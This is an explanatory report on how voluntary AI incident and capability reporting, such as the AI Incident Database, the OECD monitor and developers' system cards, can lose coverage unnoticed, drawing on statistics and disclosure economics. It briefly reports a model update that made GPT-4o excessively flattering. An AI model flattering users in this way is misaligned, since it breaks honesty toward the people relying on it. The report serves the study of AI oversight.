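# How voluntary AI incident and capability reporting can degrade unnoticed

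## What is reported voluntarily about AI, and what degradation means

In voluntary AI reporting, people and organisations disclose AI failures and capabilities without being legally required to. A developer may describe how criminals misused its model. A journalist may write about a wrongful arrest involving AI, and a volunteer may enter the article in a database. A research group may test a new model and publish the score. Much of what the public knows about how often AI systems cause harm and how capable they have become comes from such reports.

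Any of these people can stop, slow down or begin to count something different without telling anyone. Figures continue to appear, and a line on a chart may stay level while the harm it is meant to track grows. Silent degradation is a loss of coverage, speed or consistency in reporting that readers cannot detect from the published figures. This could clearly happen to the public record on AI, but whether it has happened is harder to determine, and the answer may differ between parts of the record.

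### Who reports, who compiles and who reads

Voluntarily reported information about AI incidents and capabilities reaches the public through four channels: incident databases that draw on news, developers' disclosures of incidents, documents released with new models, and independent trackers of capabilities.

The Responsible AI Collaborative is a non-profit organisation that exists to run the AI Incident Database (AIID). Members of the public submit news articles, and editors check them against a definition, merge articles about the same event and give each event a number. The database's site names only two incident editors and credits one of them, Daniel Atherton, with 902 new incidents, compared with 156 for all anonymous contributors combined. The site lists product developers, public relations managers and policy researchers among the database's users. *Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026)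 adds central banks and intergovernmental organisations, though McGregor is the project's executive director and was appealing for sponsors at the time.

The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) belongs to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, which intends it mainly for policymakers. The OECD's expert group on AI incidents develops AIM with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how software selects the events. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. A small language model discards events that seem unrelated to AI harm, and a larger one checks the rest. Another model writes the title, summary and labels.

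In both cases a journalist has to write the story first. Booth (2026) reports Atherton's view in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that journalists cover only some real incidents, and that contributors submit only some of those stories to AIID. The stories also lack details an investigator would want. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that public material rarely includes an AI agent's chain of thought, the text in which the system worked through its task.

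Developers hold such material, and sometimes they publish an account of what went wrong. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. It later explained that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, might together have caused the problem. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that it had intercepted a large cyber attack carried out with its coding assistant. The company at fault or under attack both reports the incident and compiles the record of it, and it chooses when to publish and how much detail to give. Customers, security specialists, regulators and journalists read these posts. Disclosures can reach AIID and AIM through news coverage, so a developer's silence can also leave those databases with fewer incidents.

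A system card, or model card, is a document in which a developer describes a model's properties, tests and safeguards. It is one kind of capability report, which is any published account of what a model can do, including a single test result. Outside researchers compile comparisons from what developers publish. One is in *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI), which policymakers and journalists use as a reference. Nearly all leading developers published results on the usual capability tests, but most cells in the table for safety, fairness and similar tests were empty. Stanford HAI notes that companies test internally but rarely disclose the results in a form that outsiders can compare, so a model with an empty cell may still have been tested.

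Capability trackers that are independent of developers run tests themselves or gather results from others, and keep a running table. Stanford HAI names Artificial Analysis, Epoch's Benchmarking Hub and Arena as groups that shape how people perceive model performance. Their staff both report and compile the results, and forecasters, journalists and companies choosing a model read the tables. This work is voluntary, since no law requires a tracker to test the next model or to test it the same way as the last.

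Some writers use "voluntary" more narrowly. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, separates voluntary reporting, which usually goes to a government agency or a professional group, from "citizen reporting" by the public, journalists and watchdogs. Both are voluntary in the wider sense, because no law requires them. Most of the record on AI is voluntary in that sense, but some reporting is now mandatory. In July 2025, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found that China and the European Union had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI. California has since passed one. The European and Californian mandates cover only the most serious cases, as Booth observes, and those reports go to the authorities.

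Voluntary records already serve as evidence for policy. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, a 2026 working paper, sorts AIM's entries into 14 themes and separates those whose share of media coverage was growing from those whose share was intermittent or shrinking. Its stated purpose is to inform discussion of AI's real-world effects. OECD's page *AI Incidents* says that incidents in the media and in academic publications are probably a small subset of the total, but it still infers an "exponential increase" from them and expects the data to inform risk assessments. That inference can be sound only if the subset stays roughly the same fraction of the total.

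### Coverage, delay, definition and breaks in series

Coverage is the share of relevant events or models that a reporting system captures. If 100 incidents happen and 20 of them reach a database, its coverage is 20 per cent. Anyone can look up the 20. The 100 is usually unknown, although some older systems have come close to measuring it: Wei and Heim cite a study which estimated that 91 per cent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the reporting systems of the US Federal Aviation Administration. (Their own use of "coverage" is different. They mean the range of people whom a system invites to report.)

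A database can cover one country well and another hardly at all. According to Stanford HAI, AIID leans towards English-language media and prominent cases. Its coverage also shifts with its editors' interests. Atherton (2026) describes in *AI Incident Roundup* how reports of manipulated media around an election in Kosovo led him to search the local press there, working backwards in time. At least 15 of the 148 entries that AIID gained between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo. Coverage of Kosovo improved, but the increase in entries does not show that harm there increased. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as measures of how often incidents occur.

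Reporting delay is the time between an event, or a model's release, and its appearance in the public record. AIM's software processes events that are one to four days old. AIID's delay varies far more, and the same batch from the summer of 2026 includes a wrongful arrest from June 2021 in which Maryland police allegedly relied on facial recognition. Delay causes right truncation, which means that some events have happened but are not yet in the dataset. Atherton mentions several developments with AI agents near the end of July that he processed too late for the roundup. A reader who took the batch as a full account of those three months would have missed them. In almost any incident series, the counts for the most recent period are too low at first and rise as later entries are added.

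A reporting system's definition of an incident determines what it counts. The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. It calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm an AI hazard. AIID also accepts cases in which an AI system nearly caused harm, such as a 2026 entry about a Waymo robotaxi that reportedly entered light-rail tracks in Phoenix, and the passenger then got out. Under the OECD's wording, that event looks more like a hazard. Wei and Heim found no consensus on the matter as of July 2025.

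Where software applies the rule, the choice of software is in practice part of the definition, because another model might sort doubtful cases differently, and there are many of them. For example, the airline Qantas planned to cut 850 jobs as it outsourced work and adopted more AI. AIM listed the plan as an incident in November 2026 on the grounds that job losses violate labour rights, but a stricter reader of the same definition could have left it out.

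A break in series is a point where a change of definition, method or contributors means earlier and later figures cannot be compared. AIM had a clear one in November 2024, when the OECD replaced traditional machine-learning classifiers with large language models. The OECD announced the change and began relabeling older entries with the new method, which is the right way to repair a break. It is harder to tell whether smaller changes are breaks. By November 2026, the explanations beside AIM's entries referred to categories called "Complementary Information" and "Beneficial Use", which were not in the OECD's methodology in September 2025. These categories may only name events that the software had always excluded. If they also include events that would previously have counted as incidents or hazards, they would lower the count.

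A rate of harm also needs a denominator, which here is exposure, the amount of AI use in which harm could occur. Dividing the number of incidents by exposure would show whether AI use was becoming more or less dangerous. Nobody publishes this rate for AI as a whole, so compilers use substitutes. On the front page of *AIM*, the OECD says that incidents seem to attract more media attention lately but have fallen as a share of all AI news. The volume of AI news is a poor substitute for exposure, because extra stories about chip makers' stock prices would lower the percentage without making anyone safer.

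### What makes degradation silent

Constant under-reporting is a less serious fault than degradation. A database that captures one in five incidents every year gives totals that are far too low, but its count still doubles when incidents double. If the share captured falls to one in ten, incidents can double while the count stays the same. This is false stability, in which a series stays flat or moves only slightly because changes in reporting offset changes in the world.

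Reporting can degrade even while the number of recorded incidents rises. Stanford HAI finds a "consistent and sharp increase" in both of the main incident series, AIID and AIM. This increase is consistent with a steeper true rise if coverage fell during those years, or with a gentler one if journalists were simply paying more attention to AI. Booth gives the latter as Atherton's explanation for part of the increase.

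A revision need not mislead people if the compiler announces it and they read the announcement. AIID's contributors keep adding past events, so the totals for earlier years keep changing. Stanford HAI says this in a footnote to its chart of AIID's annual counts, although in the footnote directly above it praises AIID for its "stable incident records". The same warning appears beside the chart in Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), which republishes an earlier edition of the series.

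But the note about the revision does not always accompany the totals. Stanford HAI's list of chapter highlights gives 362 incidents for 2025 and 233 for 2024 without mentioning a revision. Help Net Security, a trade publication for security professionals, repeated both totals in *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*, also without a warning. For someone who sees the totals only in these places, the revision is silent, although the compiler hid nothing. An investigator who wants to know whether a change was silent therefore has to follow the figure from the database to the places where people read it.

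### Three separate questions

Evidence on this subject can bear on three different claims, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

Hardly anyone disputes that AI incident reporting is incomplete. Atherton, the OECD and Our World in Data all say this about the data they publish. A single comparison with a fuller source is enough to prove that a source is incomplete.

To show that reporting is getting less complete, someone has to make the same comparison for at least two dates, using the same definition each time. A long list of missing incidents from 2026 is no evidence of decline unless someone has searched equally hard for missing incidents from 2023.

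A change in reporting has misled people only if they took the resulting figure at face value in a forecast, policy or published statement that would otherwise have been different. A series can degrade badly without misleading anyone if its readers know about the problem and allow for it.

Booth's article contains a case where reporting is certainly incomplete but may not have degraded. Simon Mylius, a researcher affiliated with MIT FutureTech, and his colleagues built a tool that uses a language model to sort AIID's entries by type of harm. By its sorting, reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025, while reports of other kinds of harm rose. It is unclear whether the entries became less complete for the two kinds that fell. There may have been less misinformation and discrimination, newspaper editors may have lost interest in a familiar story, or AIID's contributors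 may have been busy with other subjects. The tool, which its makers had not fully validated, may also have misclassified some entries. Booth wrote that reports had decreased, and did not claim that the harm had. An official who cited the same counts as proof that AI discrimination was declining would be claiming more than they show, but proving the official wrong would still require evidence that it was not declining.

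## How changes in reporting produce a flat line

Suppose a database publishes a yearly count of harms caused by AI chatbots. Its size depends on how much people used chatbots, how often that use led to harm, and how likely each harm was to end up in the database:

reported count = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × probability that a harm reaches the count

If people held 10 million conversations, one in 100,000 led to harm, and a fifth of those harms were reported to the database, it would contain 20 entries. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), including AIID's McGregor, name the same three factors when they warn against reading raw counts as trends in risk.

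Because the factors multiply, a rise in one can cancel a fall in another. If chatbot use triples and each conversation is as risky as before, the count stays flat when the chance that an incident reaches it falls to a third of its old value. If use triples and reporting is unchanged, the count also stays flat when each conversation becomes a third as risky. The published line is the same in both cases, even though the actual number of incidents triples in the first and holds steady in the second.

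Strictly, the last factor is the average number of entries per harm, which can be more than one. AIM groups articles about the same event only within a four-day window, so Mengesha and colleagues expect it to split some incidents into several entries when newspapers cover the story again later. AIID sometimes puts related incidents under one title. A change in either practice would change the count even if the harm stayed the same.

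### Why more counts do not help

Even a long run of data would not separate harm from reporting, for a mathematical reason. Statisticians often assume that the true number of events follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events, with a mean of λ. In the identity above, λ is exposure times harm per unit of exposure. If the probability that someone reports any given event is p, the reported counts also follow a Poisson distribution, with a mean of λp, as Bradshaw and Blei (2024) explain in *A Bayesian Model of Underreporting for Sexual Assault on College Campuses*.

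A world with 200 expected events a year and 40 per cent reporting produces 80 reports a year on average, and so does a world with 800 expected events and 10 per cent reporting. Any given count is as likely in one world as in the other, so no test on the counts can tell them apart. When Bradshaw and Blei simulated such data, adding observations made the estimate of expected reports, λp, increasingly precise, but some uncertainty about the reporting rate, p, always remained. They also cite Moreno and Girón (1998), who found that some standard ways of trying to assume nothing about either the number of events or the reporting rate make the expected number of true events infinite.

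*Comment on "Under-reported data analysis with INAR-hidden Markov chains"* (2018) studies disease counts in which this month's cases partly depend on last month's. It proves that, for one common family of models, nobody can use the pattern of reported cases over time to distinguish constant under-reporting from a process in which the influence of past cases fades geometrically. Anyone who estimates a reporting rate from such a series therefore has to assume how the disease spreads.

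The missing information has to come from outside the counts, such as from a survey of people who may have been harmed or a second source with complete records for a small area. *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (2021) recommends using data on what affects reporting and on what affects the events themselves. For an incident database, the number of hours editors worked each month would be useful, since it affects how many incidents get entered but not how many happen.

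### Three invented examples

The figures in this table are invented. Each example has a flat published count and a rising number of true events.

| Mechanism | Period | True events | Share counted | Published count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage loss | Year 1 | 200 | 40% | 80 |
| Coverage loss | Year 2 | 400 | 20% | 80 |
| Coverage loss | Year 3 | 800 | 10% | 80 |
| Delay | Quarter 1 | 100 | 60% | 60 |
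| Delay | Quarter 2 | 130 | 46% | about 60 |
| Definition | Old rule | 120 | 100% | 120 |
| Definition | New rule | 180 | 67% | 120 |

In the coverage example, harm quadruples but the reported count stays flat. This can happen simply because a database's volunteers have limited time. If they can process 80 events a year, they will enter 80 whether 200 or 800 happened, even if no volunteer leaves or lowers their standards. The count can also mislead when it rises. If events went from 200 to 400 to 800 while coverage fell from 40 to 25 to 15 per cent, the counts would be 80, 100 and 120, and readers would see a 50 per cent increase when events had quadrupled.

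Delay works differently because the missing entries are only late. For example, contributors might enter 60 of 100 events before the end of the first quarter, and about 60 of 130, or 46 per cent, before the end of the second. If they had again entered 60 per cent on time, the second count would have been 78, showing the true rise of 30 per cent. A year later both quarters may be complete, at 100 and 130, but any decision based on the first release will already have relied on the wrong trend. Comparing a completed first quarter with a newly released second quarter is even more misleading, because the count appears to fall from 100 to 60. Statisticians can correct for delay if they know how it has been changing.

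In the definition example, events rise from 120 to 180 just as a new rule excludes a third of them. Suppose the rule would also have excluded a third of the earlier events. The count then rises from 80 to 120 under the new rule and from 120 to 180 under the old one, which is growth of 50 per cent in both cases. The line is flat only when someone joins the earlier count under the old rule, 120, to the later count under the new rule, also 120. Relabelling the old entries, as the OECD has begun to do for AIM, avoids this.

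In the identity, all three mechanisms lower the probability that a harm is in the count when someone reads it. They can occur together, and ruling out a change of definition does not rule out the other two.

### Six filters between a harm and a count

That probability is itself a product. Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a public incident database as a funnel with six stages:

1. Detection: the harm happens and someone is able to notice it.
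2. Attribution: someone recognises it as a failure of AI.
3. Recording: someone makes a record of the harm, and the record survives.
4. Disclosure: the record reaches a person who reports it.
5. Capture: the database picks up the report.
6. Scope: the report fits the database's definition.

In their example of a harm that rarely gets through, a credit-scoring model penalises people from certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. The harm is real but spread thinly across applicants. None of them can afford to bring a case, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the system before anyone identifies the pattern. At the other extreme, a fatal autonomous vehicle crash that a regulator investigates passes almost every stage.

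Nobody has measured the pass rates for AI, but suppose that 90 per cent of the harms that reach each of the six stages get through it. About 53 per cent (0.9⁶) would then get through all six. If the pass rate at every stage slipped to 80 per cent, only about 26 per cent would. Coverage would have halved, which is enough to hide a doubling of harm, although no single stage would have lost much. For one stage to cause the same loss alone, its pass rate would have to fall from 90 per cent to about 44 per cent, and whoever ran that stage would probably notice.

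The people who run a database see little of this funnel. Editors at AIID can count the submissions they reject and the articles waiting in their queue, so they know something about capture and scope, but they cannot count the loan applicants who never learned that software had scored them. A database's coverage could therefore fall because of changes at the four earlier stages, even if the database kept the same staff, rules and software for years and documented all of them.

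### When a biased series still gives the right trend

People who use incomplete data often argue that the trend is right even if the level is wrong. Public health agencies have relied on this argument for decades. In its 2001 guidelines for evaluating disease surveillance, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) accepts that a system that misses many cases can still be useful for following trends, as long as its sensitivity, the CDC's term for coverage, "remains reasonably constant over time".

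The algebra supports this. Write N for the true number of events and p for coverage, with subscripts for two periods. The ratio of the reported counts is then:

(N₂ × p₂) / (N₁ × p₁) = (N₂ / N₁) × (p₂ / p₁)

If coverage is the same in both periods, p₂/p₁ equals one and the ratio of the counts equals the true ratio, although low coverage makes the counts smaller and so more affected by random noise. Mengesha and colleagues use the same reasoning to argue that comparisons over time are more reliable than absolute estimates, provided the measurement protocol stays fixed.

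Even if a database captures a constant share of each kind of harm, its total can misstate the trend. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it always captures 80 per cent of robotaxi crashes and 5 per cent of unfair credit decisions. In the first year there are 100 of each, so it records 80 crashes and 5 credit decisions. In the second year there are again 100 crashes but 400 unfair credit decisions, so it records 80 and 20. Total harm has risen from 200 cases to 500, but the number of entries has risen only from 85 to 100. The count for each category shows the right trend, but the total understates the increase because harm has shifted towards a category that the database hardly covers. This matters for AI because new kinds of use appear every year.

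Degradation means that p₂ is smaller than p₁, so a defence that assumes they are equal cannot answer someone who suspects degradation. A fixed protocol is not sufficient evidence of constant coverage either, because it governs only what the database or the analyst does, not whether victims recognise an AI failure or whether journalists still find it interesting.

Dividing incident counts by usage does not solve the problem either. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tried to build an AI equivalent of road deaths per mile driven. Their incident index averages AIID's entries on generative AI, disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic about banned accounts and harmful content, and lawsuits. Their usage index combines user numbers, message volumes, the amount of text processed and business spending. Between 2023 and 2025 the incident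 index grew nearly fourfold and the usage index about nineteenfold, so the ratio of incidents to usage fell by about 80 per cent. They take this to suggest that frontier AI is becoming more reliable per unit of use.

By the identity, the count divided by exposure equals harm per unit of exposure times the probability that a harm reaches the count. This ratio would fall to a fifth if AI had become five times safer per use and reporting had held steady. It would fall just as far if AI were no safer but the share of harms reaching the sources had fallen to a fifth, or if both factors had fallen to about 44 per cent of their 2023 levels. Trout and colleagues suspect that under-reporting to AIID is growing as AI becomes routine, and they call their conclusion directional, not definitive. They also recalculated the ratio after dropping one or two data series at a time, and it fell in 44 of 45 versions.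 This is good evidence that no single source produces the decline, but a loss of reporting common to several sources would give the same result.

### Losses that are not random

The examples so far have treated missing events as random. In practice, some reporters have far more to report than others, so it matters a great deal which ones stop reporting.

In another invented case, ten companies report their AI incidents to a shared database. Two large companies have 30 incidents each and eight small ones have 5 each, making 100. The next year every company's incidents double, but the two large companies stop reporting. The other eight report 10 each, so the database records 80 incidents, a fifth fewer than before, although the true total has risen to 200. The database's operators can truthfully say that 80 per cent of its members still take part, but those members account for only 40 per cent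 of incidents. Average incidents per reporting company also fall, from 10 to 8, which looks like an improvement in safety even though incidents doubled at every company.

The mix of reports changes too. If the large companies that stopped reporting had mostly reported criminal misuse of their models, and the small ones that remain mostly report software errors, misuse would seem to have almost disappeared. Someone allocating a safety budget would then move money away from a growing problem. If the companies that stopped reporting had been a random sample, the total would still be too low, but the proportions would be roughly right.

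Mengesha and colleagues found what may be a real case while looking for data on AI-enabled attacks on banks. The American telecommunications company Verizon publishes an annual report on data breaches, drawing on cases from its own investigators, police forces, forensic firms and insurers. Its contributors vary from year to year. Recorded breaches at large financial organisations fell from 117 in the year to October 2024 to 50 in the following year, while those across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Mengesha and colleagues think noise and the changing contributors explain the fall better than a real drop in attacks. They had no list of contributors to check this against, and the size of the organisation was unknown for more than two thirds of the sector's breaches in each year, so some of those breaches may have been at large organisations.

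Non-random loss can happen without any reporter leaving. Mengesha and colleagues list drama, novelty, an obvious link to AI and an English-speaking victim among the features that make an incident likely to enter a public database. Novelty fades with repetition, so news outlets that covered the first lawyer to file a brief full of court cases invented by a chatbot probably won't cover the five-hundredth. Coverage of a harm can therefore fall because the harm has become common, and when it does, the loss is greatest in the categories that are growing fastest.

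### False alarms when reporting improves

Conversely, if coverage rises from 20 to 40 per cent while the number of events stays the same, the count doubles. CDC lists greater public awareness, new diagnostic tests and new surveillance methods among the causes of such increases, and calls an outbreak that exists only in the data a "pseudo-outbreak".

Reports of sexual assault at American colleges may be an example on a national scale. Federal law requires colleges to publish the number of assaults reported to them, but students decide whether to report. Using figures from 1,973 institutions, Bradshaw and Blei found that the total rose by nearly 50 per cent between 2014 and 2018, while the number of students stayed close to 10.6 million. To separate changes in reporting from changes in the number of assaults, they took starting assumptions from a national survey that includes crimes not reported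 to the police. They estimated that the rate of assault stayed between 2.6 and 2.8 per 1,000 people a year, while the share reported rose from 17.3 per cent in 2014 to 24.2 per cent in 2018. On those estimates, the change in reporting alone would have raised the total by about 40 per cent.

This estimate necessarily depends heavily on the model's assumptions. The model allows a college's reporting rate to vary from year to year much more than its rate of assault, so it tends to attribute sudden changes to reporting. The national survey's estimates for people aged 18 to 20 rose from 3.2 assaults per 1,000 in 2015 to 10.1 in 2018, and Bradshaw and Blei accept that the true rate at colleges may have been increasing. Better reporting could plausibly explain most of the rise in reported assaults, but their analysis does not prove it.

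They also show that false alarms are more likely where a smaller share of assaults is reported. Randolph College had four reported assaults in 2019 and the University of South Carolina had five, but the estimated reporting rates were 53 per cent at Randolph and 14 per cent at South Carolina. If the true number of assaults stayed the same the next year, the chance that reports would rise was about 13 per cent at Randolph and 42 per cent at South Carolina. The chance that they would at least double was below 1 per cent at Randolph and 12 per cent at South Carolina.

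AI developers' figures have the same weakness. Trout and colleagues point out that a company which spends more on finding abuse will find more of it, so its published totals can rise while its service becomes safer. A policy change can have an even larger effect. In 2024 OpenAI withdrew a feature that let people make shared chats discoverable, and removed the existing links in bulk. Those removals made up more than 80 per cent of the moderation actions OpenAI took on its own initiative that year. Trout and colleagues excluded the removals because including them would have made a product decision look like a surge in harmful content.

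Better reporting can also produce a flat line. If true events fall from 200 to 100 while coverage rises from 40 to 80 per cent, the count is 80 both times, and the improvement goes unseen. A flat line that hides a rise or fall in harm is harder to catch than a false alarm, because an unchanged count gives investigators no reason to check whether coverage has changed. According to CDC, people most often ask about coverage after they notice a change in the number of cases, and investigators of an apparent outbreak often begin by looking for artefacts of reporting.

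## Why voluntary reporters stop, and how readers take silence

When a company stops reporting its incidents, only the company knows what it is leaving out. Economists have studied this kind of situation since the early 1980s, mostly in the context of sellers and stock markets. They first found that, under certain conditions, a company gains nothing by keeping quiet.

### Why silence should not pay

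Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the result in 1981. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) imagines a salesman who has several pieces of data about his product. He can reveal or conceal any of them but cannot lie, perhaps because a demonstration would expose him or the law forbids false advertising. The better the buyer thinks the product is, the more she orders and the more commission he earns. If revealing data costs nothing and the buyer can tell when he is holding something back, she assumes that whatever he withholds is very unfavourable, so his best response is to reveal everything.

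Suppose AI developers have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each wants readers to believe its score is high. If every developer kept quiet, readers would assume each had the average score, 50, so every developer above 50 would publish. Readers would then know that the silent ones were between 0 and 50 and would assume 25, so those above 25 would publish too. The assumed score would fall to 12.5, then to 6.25, and this process, which economists call unravelling, would continue until only a developer with a score of zero had no reason to publish.

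If AI reporting worked like this, it could hardly degrade unnoticed, because readers would treat every missing report as bad news.

### When keeping quiet pays

Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that unravelling stops early if disclosure is costly, for example because competitors learn something useful from it. The higher the fixed cost, the better a company's news has to be before the company discloses it (summarised in Richardson, *Discretionary Disclosure*, 2001).

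In the example, suppose that a developer loses the equivalent of 10 points by publishing. Let t be the score at which a developer is indifferent between publishing and staying silent. If everyone below t stays silent, sceptical readers correctly assume that a silent developer scores t/2 on average. A developer at t gets t − 10 by publishing and t/2 by staying silent. These are equal when t is 20, so developers below 20 stay silent. If the loss is 20 points, developers below 40 stay silent, and in general the cut-off is twice the loss.

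Readers may also be naive and assume that a silent developer has the average score, 50. A developer that counts the drawbacks of publishing as a loss of 10 points then publishes only if its score is above 60, because its score minus 10 must be more than 50.

| Cost of publishing | What readers assume about silence | Who stays silent | Average published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The worst | Almost nobody | 50 |
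| 10 | The true average of silent developers | Those below 20 | 60 |
| 20 | The true average of silent developers | Those below 40 | 70 |
| 0 | 50 | Those below 50 | 75 |
| 10 | 50 | Those below 60 | 80 |

The true average is 50 in every row. If the cost of publishing rises from 10 to 20, developers scoring between 20 and 40 stop publishing, and the average published score rises from 60 to 70. Someone who follows only the published scores would think developers had become safer, although none had.

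A mix of naive and sceptical readers gives an intermediate result. If readers are split evenly and developers care about the average opinion, a cost of 10 leads every developer below about 47 to stay silent. The sceptical half still judge silence correctly, but they can't restore full disclosure by themselves.

Concern about competitors doesn't explain every silence. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that would affect their company's share price but not its future earnings, such as a forecast of annual profits. Economists usually cite him for the explanation that investors are unsure whether the manager has any information to disclose, so a silent manager may not be withholding anything.

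To see how much cover this gives, suppose that publishing is free and readers are sceptical, but a share u of developers never tested their models and so have no score to publish. If the untested models are also spread evenly from 0 to 100, their average is 50. A developer that did test stays silent if its score is below the average of everyone who is silent, so the cut-off t satisfies:

t = [50u + (1 − u)(t/100)(t/2)] / [u + (1 − u)(t/100)]

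Developers with scores below about 24 can hide among those that have not tested if only 10 per cent have not, and the threshold rises to about 41 if half have not. Someone looking at the empty cells in Stanford HAI's table of safety tests has a similar problem, because they cannot tell whether a developer skipped a test or disliked the result. The same is true of incidents. Buie-Moltz points out in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*, an article from the University of Virginia's business school, that companies cannot disclose behaviour they never detect. Some companies are silent because they monitor their systems poorly, so a company that has found something bad can stay silent and be mistaken for one of them.

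Milgrom's salesman also cannot lie, whereas readers often have no way to check an AI developer's results. Developers tend to publish evaluations of capabilities and risks, but *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that they often explain little about their methods and give too little detail for outsiders to reproduce the results. If readers discount a good score because they can't check it, the developer gains less by publishing it. Verrecchia's later work is consistent with this. According to Richarson, it shows that companies withhold less when their information is more precise, because withholding precise information hurts them more.

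In a simple count of incidents, a company that reports nothing gets the best possible result. It adds no more to the total than a company where nothing went wrong. In the example, this would be like giving every silent developer a score of 100, and then nobody would publish.

These models predict the direction of an effect better than its size. Verrecchia's *Essays on Disclosure* (2001) describes the field as a collection of highly stylised models with no central theory. It notes that models in which a company chooses whether to disclose typically treat the market as a single reader. But an AI developer's post about an incident reaches customers, regulators, rivals and criminals, and it may reassure some while alarming or helping others.

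### How people read silence in practice

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested the theory in laboratory experiments. A sender with private information chose whether to disclose it to a receiver, who then had to act. The researchers also asked senders how they thought receivers would act, and asked receivers what they believed about the information senders had withheld.

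Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so unravelling was incomplete. How much they withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Receivers also acted on their beliefs, but many were not sceptical enough about silence, so the senders who withheld information were responding sensibly to how receivers behaved.

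Jin and colleagues found this lack of scepticism where receivers did not get repeated feedback. Receivers who learn after each round what senders withheld can correct their guesses. Readers of AI reports rarely get such feedback, because if neither the developer nor anyone else publishes an incident, they never find out about it. This makes the laboratory result more worrying for AI than for a product that people buy every week and can judge for themselves.

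Professional investors have more experience and more money at stake than players in a laboratory, but they make a similar mistake. *The Dog that Did Not Bark*, a study of companies that publish no earnings forecast, finds that share prices do not fully reflect what the missing forecast implies. It also points out that such mispricing changes the pressure on companies to disclose. A VoxEU column on voluntary disclosure concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what silence means.

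### Companies that stopped forecasting their earnings

Many American companies voluntarily publish earnings guidance, which is a forecast of their own profits. Researchers can see what kinds of companies stop publishing it.

Voluntary reporters usually stop without announcing it. Houston, Lev and Tucker (2008), in *To Guide or Not to Guide?*, studied 222 companies that had routinely given quarterly earnings guidance and stopped between 2002 and early 2005. Only a few announced the decision and explained it.

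*Is silence golden?* (Chen, Matsumoto and Rajgopal, 2011) covers companies that announced they would stop giving earnings guidance and "quiet stoppers", which stopped without an announcement. Compared with companies that continued, the stoppers had performed worse beforehand, operated in more uncertain conditions and had fewer informed investors. Some of those that announced the decision did not expect to have good news to report. Others had long-term investors and so had less reason to give guidance. Poor prospects are therefore a common reason to stop, but a reader who assumed them of every stopper would sometimes be wrong.

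An earlier version, Chen, Matsumoto and Rajgopal's draft of October 2006, followed 96 companies that announced between October 2000 and January 2006 that they would stop quarterly guidance altogether (72 companies) or give only annual guidance (24). Their share prices fell by an average of 4.8 per cent over the three days around the announcement, and fell furthest at the companies that went on to perform worst. Investors evidently took an announced stop as bad news, as the theory predicts. Nobody can measure the same reaction when a company stops quietly, because there is no announcement for investors to react to.

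The companies often gave a more flattering reason for stopping. When Coca-Cola ended its guidance in December 2002, it said it hoped investors would focus on the long run. The 2006 draft found no evidence that the companies that stopped had more long-term investors. The published version did find a link for some of the companies that announced they were stopping, which gives the innocent explanation some support.

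Coca-Cola's announcement came immediately before the peak in such decisions, and at least 13 companies in the draft cited what other companies were doing. The medical-equipment maker Datascope, for instance, said in January 2003 that it was stopping "along with other leading companies". When a respected company stops reporting, silence looks more normal, and investors can infer less from the next company's silence. Reporters may therefore leave in clusters, which would damage a series much more than if each left at random.

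After companies stopped, analysts' forecasts of their earnings became less accurate and differed more from one another, even though the companies in the draft were putting more information into their earnings press releases. Just as many analysts followed the companies, and their share prices were no more volatile, so anyone who watched only those two measures would not have noticed that the forecasts had got worse.

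Quiet stops are also hard to date. Chen and colleagues explain in the draft that a researcher using a database of company forecasts has to decide how many quarters of forecasts count as a habit and how many missing quarters count as a stop. They also found several published forecasts that the database had missed, so a company could seem to have stopped when it hadn't. Deciding what counts as a habit or a stop would be harder still for a researcher studying an AI developer that had never published its incidents on a regular schedule.

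Investors eventually learn a listed American company's actual earnings because the company must publish them. Readers of an AI developer's incident reports get no comparable figure later showing how many incidents the developer left out.

### What reporting costs an AI developer

Brundage and colleagues argued in 2020 that an organisation that shares an AI incident bears the harm, such as bad publicity, while everyone who learns from it benefits. Stein-Perlman, Lodemann and colleagues quote this argument in a compilation on AI incident reporting, along with a 2023 survey by Schuett and colleagues. Of the survey's 51 respondents, 96 per cent agreed that leading AI companies should report accidents and near misses to appropriate government bodies and to one another. But the compilers knew of no incident reporting policy at any major AI company when they wrote. Few companies would find it worthwhile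 to start reporting alone, even if almost everyone favours the practice.

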